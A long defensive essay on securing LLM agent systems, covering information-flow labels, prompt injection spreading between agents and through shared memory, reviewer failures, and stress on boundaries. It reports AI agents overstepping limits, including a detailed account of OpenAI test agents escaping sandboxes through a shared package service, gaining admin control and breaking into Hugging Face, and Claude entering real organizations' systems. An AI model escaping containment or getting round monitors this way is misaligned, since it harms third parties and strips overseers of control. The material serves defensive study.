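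The monitor also blocks an honest reply, because the reply has the same label. The definition does not count this as a fault, since the reference agent has the same monitor and can't send the reply either. An agent that is allowed to do nothing is relatively secure, so designers have to measure usefulness separately. When the monitor blocks a message, the error message can also leak the private notes if it shows the attacker what the agent tried to send.

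One of Dongol's theorems supports a simple alternative to labels. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that an injection might use. For agents with a fixed plan, this guarantees relative security whatever the plan is, under assumptions that include there being only one unwanted call per injection. But an agent that has to answer an email after reading it would lose the tool it needs.

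Relative security covers only leaks, so a fraudulent refund that reveals nothing is outside the definition. It also doesn't apply to agents like Twin Agent that choose each step as they go, because they have no fixed plan to compare. Nor does it measure how much leaks. If the reference agent lets an attacker check one guess at a secret, an injection that reveals the entire secret still satisfies the definition, because for any two secrets, some guess would have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out.

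### How a choice can leak one bit

Labels that follow data can miss information revealed by the agent's choices. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so each message passes the label check. But the quarantined model was also given the user's private notes, and an injection can make its answer depend on them. The attacker then learns one bit about the notes. The honest reference agent's answer depends only on the email, so relative security fails.

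The support assistant could have the same flaw. Suppose the quarantined model reads a customer's message together with the staff's private notes, and its answer decides which of two standard replies the customer gets. Neither reply contains private information, but the choice between them can reveal some. Each choice reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who could ask a different question each time could identify one value among a million from about 20 answers.

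FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak either. Its guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes or in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol modelled only the normal mode and left the strict one for later work. Tallam and Miller point out that the number of times a loop runs, the presence of an error and the time a step takes can also reveal secrets. They suggest capping loops that depend on confidential data and returning errors in the same form as ordinary results.

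A simpler option in this case is for the shop to show the quarantined model only the customer's message when it answers the question, so its answer can't depend on the private notes.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted instructions

Some tasks require an agent to let untrusted text decide what it does. Costa and colleagues found that what the agent read affected the correct sequence of actions in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because its label check cannot distinguish them from prompt injections.

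For some of these tasks, the quarantined model can choose from a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, and the planning model can act on the choice. An attacker could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong item, but couldn't add a new one. A menu is less useful for debugging, where the agent can't know in advance what it will need to do. In the bug-fixing test by Hu and colleagues, a two-model agent whose privileged model received nothing from the quarantined model completed no tasks.

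### Text that misleads a person

Even if untrusted text never reaches the model that can call tools, it may still reach a person. In Willison's example, the user reads a summary that an attacker may have influenced. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing a fake system message that tells the reader to forward a file to an outside address. If a summary of that document repeats the message, an employee may obey it. The agent makes no forbidden tool call, so no policy applies.

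Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to detect attacks, but thinks it may be useful for warning people about suspicious text, since an unnecessary warning does little harm. A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and an employee who received one might never open the original.

### Who writes the policies

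CaMeL's designers wrote in their paper that prompt injection was still not solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who must approve too many actions may stop paying attention. Willison was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He still had not fully figured out Amazon's permissions system after two decades of work involving application security.

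Each CaMeL tool has its own policy function, so a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest keeping the rules in one place and dividing actions into three risk levels. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's environment might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need full checks and stronger approval. They did not test this scheme with CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check some policies before a plan runs, but someone still has to decide what the policies should require.

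General rules rarely fit a particular business. A rule against refunds that depend on untrusted data would block every refund at the shop, because the order number comes from the customer. The shop needs an exception for the logged-in customer's own orders. If it later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, someone will have to work out another rule.

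## Stopping spread between agents and through shared memory

CaMeL and similar designs keep untrusted text away from agents that can act. Many systems have no such separation. Their agents exchange free-text messages, pass on summaries and keep notes that others read later, so one malicious email can affect agents that never received it.

### How a compromise travels

Suppose the shop replaces its fixed forms with free-text messages and gives its support agents a shared notes file. If a customer's message takes control of the agent that reads the mail, that agent can send another agent new instructions, or write a misleading summary that leads it to issue a refund. The compromised agent can also change a shared file, such as the list of refund rules, or save a note in long-term memory, where another agent may read it next month.

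Messages and summaries usually reach only agents working on the same case. Files and memory can carry a compromise into other cases, and to agents that start after the first compromised agent is shut down.

An agent that acts on a false summary may issue one wrong refund, but the compromise spreads only if the agent also passes on the attacker's instructions.

### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of malicious text copying itself from agent to agent. In its test workflow, only the first agent read the outside email, PDF or web page, and other agents, such as a summarizer and an editor, refined the result. The main tests covered 360 combinations of 120 user instructions and three kinds of attack, and compared malicious text that made agents repeat it with text that did not.

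In most tests, the self-copying text was more successful than text that did not copy itself. The difference was clearest when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, because the non-copying text then rarely got past the second agent. This restriction also cut the success rate of self-copying text by about 20%, since a single agent that ignored the text could stop it from spreading further.

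Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised from the start. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in the largest after about 11, so making the town five times as large little more than doubled the time to full infection.

Putting the sender's name in front of each message reduced successful attacks in the workflow by only 5%. Combining names with a special marker between words stopped every attack. That result is fragile, because the marker alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adjusted their method, and then 76% of attempts succeeded.

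These experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old. GPT-4o, the newer model, ignored malicious text more often but carried out the attack more reliably once compromised.

Later researchers moved from small test systems to real agent platforms. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spread over several hops between agents on one platform, OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes spread across different platforms, without human action, through files that agents save and reload. It also reports that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one. Conventional integrity rules mainly restrict who can change a file, but an agent can pick up an attacker's instructions just by reading, so designers need to restrict both reading and writing.

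### Why an agent may believe a colleague

An agent may reject a request in a document but follow the same request when it comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models. Fifteen carried out a harmful request from a retrieved document, and all 18 did so when another agent passed it on.

One possible reason is that models have to infer a text's origin from clues in the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 injection attempts, attacks succeeded more often the more strongly a model's internal state represented the injected text as coming from the user. A message from another agent often reads like a user's request, so a model may confuse the two.

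Where an instruction appears also affects how often an agent follows it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, placed identical instructions in different parts of an agent's surroundings. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often when they appeared in documentation, such as a README or to-do file, as when they appeared in code or data files. Agents often leave notes for one another in documentation, so a shared to-do list may be a riskier channel than a shared table of numbers.

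Anthropic warns of a similar problem with subagents, which a main agent launches to do part of its work. A subagent can read a hostile web page and return only the facts, like the quarantined model in the dual-model pattern. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than the page, an attacker gains influence by going through the subagent. A summary of an untrusted page should therefore stay untrusted, as it does in FIDES.

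A test in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) suggests that labeling a message as coming from a "teammate" has little effect by itself on whether a model accepts it. The researchers gave models drafts containing wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft came from a "teammate", 25.0% when it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. The differences were also small for two other models. With 64 to 70 questions per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the draft itself misled all three models far more than its label did.

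Labels seem to matter more when an agent is choosing whom to consult. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a coordinating agent four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. Swapping the labels that showed which subagents belonged to the coordinator's own model family nearly tripled how often it obtained the risky advice. When another subagent contradicted that advice, the coordinator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. The researchers found only 760 such cases in 27,826 runs, using another model to judge what had happened.

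Of the three defences tested, hiding the subagents' identities helped most consistently. The harness can still record which agent sent each message without showing the name to the model, and it should base permissions on the task.

### When spread dies out

A simple model shows how much the number of connections matters. Suppose each compromised agent reaches *n* others and compromises each with probability *p*. On average, it compromises

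*R* = *np*

new agents. Those agents compromise *R*² more between them, then *R*³, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

With *n* = 4 and *p* = 0.2, *R* is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 agents. Halving the links reduces *R* to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the compromise can keep spreading until few uncompromised agents remain.

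Reducing *p* lowers *R* just as well as reducing the number of links. The 720 failed attacks on systems with recent Claude models are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would need 250 links before *R* reached 1. But those attacks did not test messages between agents, which may succeed more often.

The model assumes that every link leads to a new agent, that a compromised agent tries each link once, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Loops break these assumptions. If two agents discuss a case for ten rounds, the attacker gets ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In a small system, loops also lead back to already compromised agents, so the formula can overestimate the total as well as underestimate it.

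A shared store can raise *n* without anyone adding a link to the diagram. If 20 agents read the shop's notes file, one poisoned note has an *n* of 20, and *n* grows as new agents start and read the file.

Agents that use the same model may also fail together. Suppose a compromised agent can message all 49 others in a system, and its message has a 20% chance of compromising all of them and an 80% chance of compromising none. The expected number of compromised agents is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8. A designer who looked only at this average would miss the 20% chance of losing the whole system.

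### Chain, hub, hierarchy and mesh

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hub, one coordinator exchanges messages with all the other agents. A hierarchy adds levels of supervision, and in a full mesh every agent can contact every other.

In the simple model with ten agents and *p* = 0.2, *R* is 0.2 for a chain and initially 1.8 for a mesh. In a hub arrangement, a compromised coordinator compromises 1.8 workers on average, while a compromised worker can reach other workers only through the coordinator. The coordinator therefore needs the strictest limits on what it reads.

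Resistance to errors follows a different pattern. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, making one agent in each produce subtle mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in systems where all the agents talked to one another, and 23.7% in chains. Hierarchies did best because the top agent could compare several answers to the same problem.

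In *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), as in the previous study, the most resilient arrangement gave the deciding agent another source of information. In their main test, the researchers lost, delayed or altered messages in 15,882 runs. Chains still completed 3.3% of the affected tasks and hierarchies 3.2%, while an arrangement they called "flat" completed 53.0%. The flat arrangement was a chain with a second route that took the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. The hierarchy's low score doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because its one supervisor received evidence from only one worker and had nothing to compare it with.

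The gap in the second study also depends on how the researchers defined success. Some tasks counted as complete only if the expected evidence had arrived, so a chain that lost its evidence message was unlikely to succeed.

A second route helps with errors, but it can also give an attacker another way in. The shop can avoid this by using the second route for data that the attacker can't influence. Its refund compartment looks up the order's price directly in the database, which corrects another agent's mistake without exposing the compartment to any more text.

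*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a different threat, in which a user asks the system to do something harmful. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that systems using GPT-4o completed. Each multi-agent system had four specialists.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
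| Hub | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest in every setting. In the browser tests, the hub gave each specialist only a small step, such as a click, so no specialist could see that the whole task was harmful. The mesh agents could all see the goal and refused more often. Compartmentalization therefore makes an agent less able to judge what its work is for, so some component that sees the whole task has to make that judgement.

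Better models largely removed the problem in some settings, and GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement. Hagag and colleagues did not test a compromised agent inside the system, so their ranking does not show which arrangement best contains such an agent.

### How memory keeps a compromise alive

Restarting an agent normally clears its conversation but not the files and notes it reads when it starts. These include project instructions, remembered preferences and the working folders of scheduled agents, and Anthropic points out that they are a growing share of what agents read. The agent reloads any malicious instruction in them at every start, so the operator has to restore a clean copy of the files as well as restart the agent.

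In Lee and Tiwari's towns, each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, age and an importance score from a model. When malicious text could influence its own score, the score rose from 1.94 to the maximum of 10 with GPT-4o, and the infection spread. When it could not, the infection died out after about three turns. A memory system should therefore not let an entry's text determine the entry's prominence.

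A poisoned entry can also lie unused until an agent with more authority reads it. Jing and colleagues cite an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which an attacker poisons memory to steal data later. They consider such cases much harder to undo than a compromise of one agent, because other agents may already have copied the entry or acted on it.

### Partitioning, provenance, expiry and review

The most direct way to limit spread is to divide memory by user and task, as AWS recommends. In the shop, agents could read a note written during one customer's case only in that customer's later cases. A malicious customer could still mislead agents about their own orders, but not about anyone else's. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory, separating privileges and monitoring how messages spread may be more robust than filtering prompts.

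Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm. If *r* sessions a day read a poisoned entry for *t* days, and it compromises each with probability *p*, the expected number of compromised sessions is

*r* × *t* × *p*.

With 50 sessions a day for 90 days and *p* = 0.01, the expected total is 45 sessions. If the entry expires after one day, the total falls to 0.5. If only one customer's cases can read the entry, and that customer returns twice in the 90 days, it falls to 0.02.

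A copy or summary of a note should keep the original's expiry date, or an agent could renew a poisoned note indefinitely by rewriting it. The agents in Lee and Tiwari's towns had a similar weakness, because retrieving a memory made it count as recent again.

Each entry also needs a record of which session wrote it and which emails, pages or earlier notes that session had read. The harness should write this record, since a compromised agent could falsify its own. After an attack, the operator can use the records to find everything that came from the malicious message. The harness can also use them to help prevent attacks, by applying the labels that FIDES and CaMeL use and blocking a refund that depends on an untrusted note. Showing the origin to the model is a much weaker defense, judging by the 5% improvement from sender names.

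*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested signed messages that carried a record of everyone who had contributed to them. In a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, signing reduced the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. Adding sanitization, narrower tool permissions and monitoring of message patterns reduced it to 1.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds.

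These figures come from older models and a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better. A signature proves only which agent sent a message, so if an attacker controls that agent and the harness signs whatever it sends, the malicious message will have a valid signature. The receiving side still has to check what the sender had read and whether the sender is allowed to make such a request.

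Some notes are useful to everyone, for example that a certain kettle often arrives with a broken lid. The shop could keep these in a separate, more trusted store that ordinary agents can read but not change. Agents would propose entries, which would be reviewed before being added. If a proposal is only a product number and a fault chosen from a list, ordinary code can check it against the returns database. A person would have to review free-text entries, so the shop should keep them few enough for that person to read each one carefully.

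None of these sources measures how well expiry or review works, so a designer who relies on them should test them.

### What shared context is worth

Strict partitioning can make agents worse at their jobs. If a customer got a refund in the morning, the agent handling the customer's second message needs a record of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) observes that shared state lets agents coordinate but also gives attackers a way in.

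Hagag and colleagues measured how sharing affects usefulness and security by letting agents see everything the other agents had done. In the browser mesh, completion of ordinary tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.6%, while completion of harmful tasks rose only from 7% to 8%. The coding mesh improved on both measures. The coding hub got worse on both, with ordinary tasks falling from 48% to 38% and harmful ones rising from 17.5% to 23.8%. Sharing therefore doesn't always trade security for usefulness, and it can reduce both. These tests again used harmful user requests, so they don't measure the danger of a poisoned memory store.

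Agents often need only a small part of the shared context. A refund log with an order number, an amount and a date would keep them from refunding the same order twice, without carrying any customer's words from one case to another.

### Whether reviewing agents are a safeguard

Adding an agent to check the others' work is a popular remedy, and it can correct honest mistakes. In one of the chains that Huang and colleagues tested, a faulty coding agent reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. They then told the agents to challenge one another's work and added an inspector to correct messages. The share rose to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

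However, a reviewer can overlook missing information. Zhou and colleagues found that 76.2% of task failures with incomplete messages produced no immediate warning. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, although ordinary code could have detected the empty fields.

Having good advice available is also not enough to ensure a safe outcome. When Mao and colleagues required the coordinator to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

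The reviewer is also a model reading hostile text, so an attacker may be able to fool it too. If one agent accepts 10% of malicious messages and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. But if both use the same model and read the same text, the same messages may fool both, and the share could stay close to 10%. A reviewer that can also send free text to every agent is effectively another hub, and an attacker who controls it can reach them all.

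A designer can reduce these risks by giving the reviewer the original evidence instead of another agent's summary, running the reviewer on a different model, and limiting its answer to approval or refusal. The reviewer should have no other tools, and the harness should enforce a refusal so that the coordinator can't overrule it. Even then, reading every message may not reveal every problem, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look ordinary.

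## Whether boundaries hold under stress

A boundary can work for months simply because nobody tries to cross it. The shop's refund check may handle honest requests correctly every day, but that record does not show what would happen if one customer sent a thousand variations of the same demand, or if the checking program crashed. Stress is any condition that makes a boundary more likely to fail than it is in ordinary use. Agent systems face five main kinds:

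- an attacker tries again and again, changing the attack after each failure;
- a capable agent keeps looking for a route to its goal after the intended route closes;
- the component that checks requests is overloaded or out of service;
- the people who approve actions are tired or have stopped reading;
- the configuration changes a little at a time until a boundary no longer does what its designer intended.

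Stress and attacks often coincide, so a failure rate measured on ordinary days can understate the risk. Suppose the refund check is out of service 1% of the time. If attacks came at random, only 1% of them would happen during an outage. But an attacker who causes an outage or waits for one will find the check down every time.

### When the check itself is down

If the component that should check an action is broken or unreachable, a system that fails closed denies the action, and one that fails open allows it.

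| Situation | The refund check fails open | The refund check fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outage | Refunds continue unchecked | Refunds wait |
| Outage caused by an attacker | The attacker can take undeserved refunds | The attacker can delay everyone's refunds |
| How staff find out | Perhaps only from the accounts | Customers complain |

Failing closed is better for refunds, because a customer can wait a day for the money but the shop may never recover a fraudulent payment. Still, a check that stops all work whenever it breaks gives staff a reason to remove it. According to Anthropic, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the first version of Claude Cowork unusable. After the harness moved to the host, Claude could still talk to the user and help find the fault when it could not run code. Designers can often do the same, blocking only the actions that need the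 missing protection.

A check that exists only as an instruction to the model may fail open even if no one designed it to. Azure SRE Agent's five safety checks were all such instructions, so when the logging service failed, nothing outside the model prevented the premature shutdown.

A working check can also block a defensive action. Willison (2026) described an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found on auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer. In a few runs, Claude noticed a malicious program running and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command. A harness could let an agent stop, without review, processes that the agent itself had started. Exempting all stop commands would be dangerous, because a compromised agent could then switch off the monitoring.

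### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. A program can make the extra attempts with little difficulty, though they would be a large obstacle for a person typing each message.

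Anthropic's published figures can be compared with the formula. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them, the success rate rose to 5–6%.

That is lower than the predicted 9.5%, even though the attackers could learn from their failures. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. Another likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If one target in twenty gives way 2% of the time and the rest never do, the average single-attempt rate is still 0.1%, but only about 4.3% of targets would give way within 100 attempts each. Each weak target would have an 87% chance of giving way in that many attempts, so an attacker who can choose targets will look for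 the weak ones.

A fixed set of attacks cannot show what else a determined person might find. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Rehberger later said his attack worked 80% of the time. A commenter pointed out to Willison that Rehberger's attack was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. The Trajectory Labs test had therefore measured resistance to a different kind of attack.

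Repeating an attack helps less against a check written in ordinary code. If the harness refuses refunds above £60, it will refuse a request for £500 even on the thousandth try, so the attacker has to find a flaw in the code. Designers can also limit the number of attempts. OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after one forbidden request, which ends the attempt on that connection. The shop could suspend automatic refunds for an account after three refusals. It would also need to count refusals across all accounts, or an attacker could open a new account after every third refusal.

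### Tired people and imperfect reviewers

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But most of the paid testers in the study described earlier let a clearly dangerous command through. A person who has approved 200 harmless requests has learned to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

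Experience changes how people supervise agents but doesn't make them reliable supervisors. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Interrupting depends on noticing that something has gone wrong, which is harder when one person is running several agents.

Auto mode stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. If an agent attempts ten such actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or 84%. An automated reviewer does not get tired, so its thousandth decision should be about as good as its first. But every customer has the same reviewer, so an attacker who finds a way to get past it on one computer can probably use the same method on many others.

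People supervise better when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's sandbox helps by removing most of the prompts. Docker's *17,600 Actions* similarly recommends adding little friction to routine, reversible actions and requiring explicit authorization for destructive ones. Docker sells software for confining agents, but the advice would apply to any vendor's product. The shop could approve small refunds automatically and send a manager only the few large ones, with the order and the customer's history.

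### When two protections fail together

Designers often add a second protection in case the first one fails. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. In practice, both may depend on the same software, password or person. When protections that share a dependency fail at once because of it, this is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. If *q* is the failure rate of each layer and *s* is the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

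*sq* + ((1 − *s*)*q*)².

With *q* = 1% and *s* = 10%, the rate at which both layers fail together is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the rate if they were independent, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of these joint failures. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce the rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.059%, so removing a shared dependency can help more than adding another layer.

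| What the protections share | What appears to be separate | What one failure can do | How to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service | Two tasks in their own containers | Let one task affect the other through the service | Give each group of tasks its own copy, with no route outside |
| A kernel | Containers on one machine | Expose every container on the machine | Put groups that distrust each other in separate virtual machines |
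| A credential | Sessions for different users | Give a thief access to every session's resources | Issue one narrow credential per session |
| A model | An agent and its reviewer | Let the same text mislead both | Use ordinary code where possible, or a different model |

The usual weakness of containers is the kernel they share. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist concluded that containers "don't contain" because of kernel flaws. Running two containers with different settings therefore adds little protection against a kernel flaw that both can reach.

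The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes how analysts at METR, which evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The analysts noted that it often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Green advises treating this with caution, and a different model might have done the same. Still, the case suggests that a designer should not assume that a second copy of a model provides an independent check.

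### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI later published a technical report explaining how the agents got out.

Each test run had its own container and no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI provided an internal service that could fetch packages from outside and keep copies. The service ran third-party software, and OpenAI gave many runs the same credential for it.

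In this design, the runs were in separate compartments with no direct connection to the internet, but they could all reach the package service, which could reach the internet. The runs' isolation from each other and from the outside world depended on that service, so whoever controlled it could defeat both boundaries.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged information between runs through the package service, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw signs of both, but those responsible for incident response did not learn how serious they were |
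| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Sent so much traffic that the service crashed | Responders found the compromise, removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the tests | OpenAI did not yet know |
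| 19–20 July | Gained wide access inside OpenAI's research systems | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

Some of the protections worked. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went around those controls through the package service, which OpenAI had left less protected.

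The rebuild fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about but left this arrangement in place. The new service ran the same kind of software and could still reach the internet, and the agents regained access through a separate flaw about two days after it came online. The rebuild also could not change what the agents' models had already learned. Some of the agents used a model that had trained while the unintended channels were open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of using the service this way.

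### Why the agents kept looking

The agents were trying to complete their tasks, without direction from an outside attacker, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved correctly in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the package service. An early warning in May also came from an agent that could not do its task because it could not reach the files it needed.

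Agents were more likely to take part in the improvised exchanges when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. A long run gives an agent more chances to find a gap, just as repeated attempts help an attacker. Training can also strengthen the habit of looking for gaps. In one training run where models were sometimes rewarded for probing their surroundings, OpenAI found that they probed more as the run went on.

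The same persistence also makes agents useful. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a sandbox product in an environment that turned out not to support it, and the model ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead, a solution he admired. Anthropic observed that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

Designers can reduce the pressure by giving agents an acceptable way to report that they cannot finish a task, and by limiting how long a run may continue without progress. They should also check for impossible tasks before starting thousands of runs. These measures do not replace a boundary, because an agent with a possible task may still find a forbidden shortcut.

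### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI made three structural changes for research code that it considers risky or untrusted:

1. The code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, so it no longer shares a kernel with the host.
2. Two separate layers of network controls limit what it can reach, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.
3. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the code can still use.

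The virtual machine addresses a weakness that agents exploited on 19 July, when they took control of an underlying machine through a publicly known kernel flaw. The second network layer should still hold if an agent takes over the sandbox and its network rules. The third change seems the most important, because the package service had let agents bypass network controls that were otherwise working.

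The two network layers give the full benefit only if they share few dependencies. If one administrator's account can change the rules in both, an attacker who steals that account can defeat both. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent tasks and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which should remove one such dependency.

OpenAI also changed how people respond to alerts. On-call teams are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue. The new rule makes human review fail closed, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. False alarms will now interrupt expensive research, so the rule will last only if researchers cannot easily overrule it.

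OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. Detection also seems to have been only part of the problem, because people saw warning signs in May and June and did not stop the agents.

The escapes continued after the changes. In late September, Green wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its latest internal model the week before, after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

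### Boundaries that change a little at a time

OpenAI has to maintain these boundaries while people keep changing the systems around them. It notes that gaps often appear through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Green quotes a member of OpenAI's agent security team, who describes thousands of researchers building environments, adding tools and changing the underlying software. Any of those changes can invalidate an assumption the security team made when it approved the environment.

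The formula for repeated attacks also applies to changes in the system. If one change in a thousand opens a gap, and the changes are independent, a thousand changes have about a 63% chance of opening at least one. Each change can look harmless on its own. At the shop, one employee might let the mail compartment save notes, and a month later another might let the refund compartment read them for context. Together, these changes would let a customer's text reach the agent that pays refunds.

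Sometimes an assumed boundary does not exist. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached real organizations' systems. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left it connected. Willison reports that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise and got into them with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment before the first run would have exposed the mistake. Repeating this check after every change would also catch gaps that open later.

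### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Many security engineers saw the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary failure to separate systems. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable software around it. Ptacek thought the escape was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, found it hard to see why anyone had expected some of OpenAI's network rules to contain highly capable agents, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might still explain them. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight but saw no reason to panic.

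OpenAI's own account of this incident largely supports them. Many runs shared one credential, a known kernel flaw went unpatched, and staff let a test continue after an alert. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also concludes that known methods would have prevented the breach. Ptacek's claim about older models is harder to assess because he offered it as a belief, not a test result.

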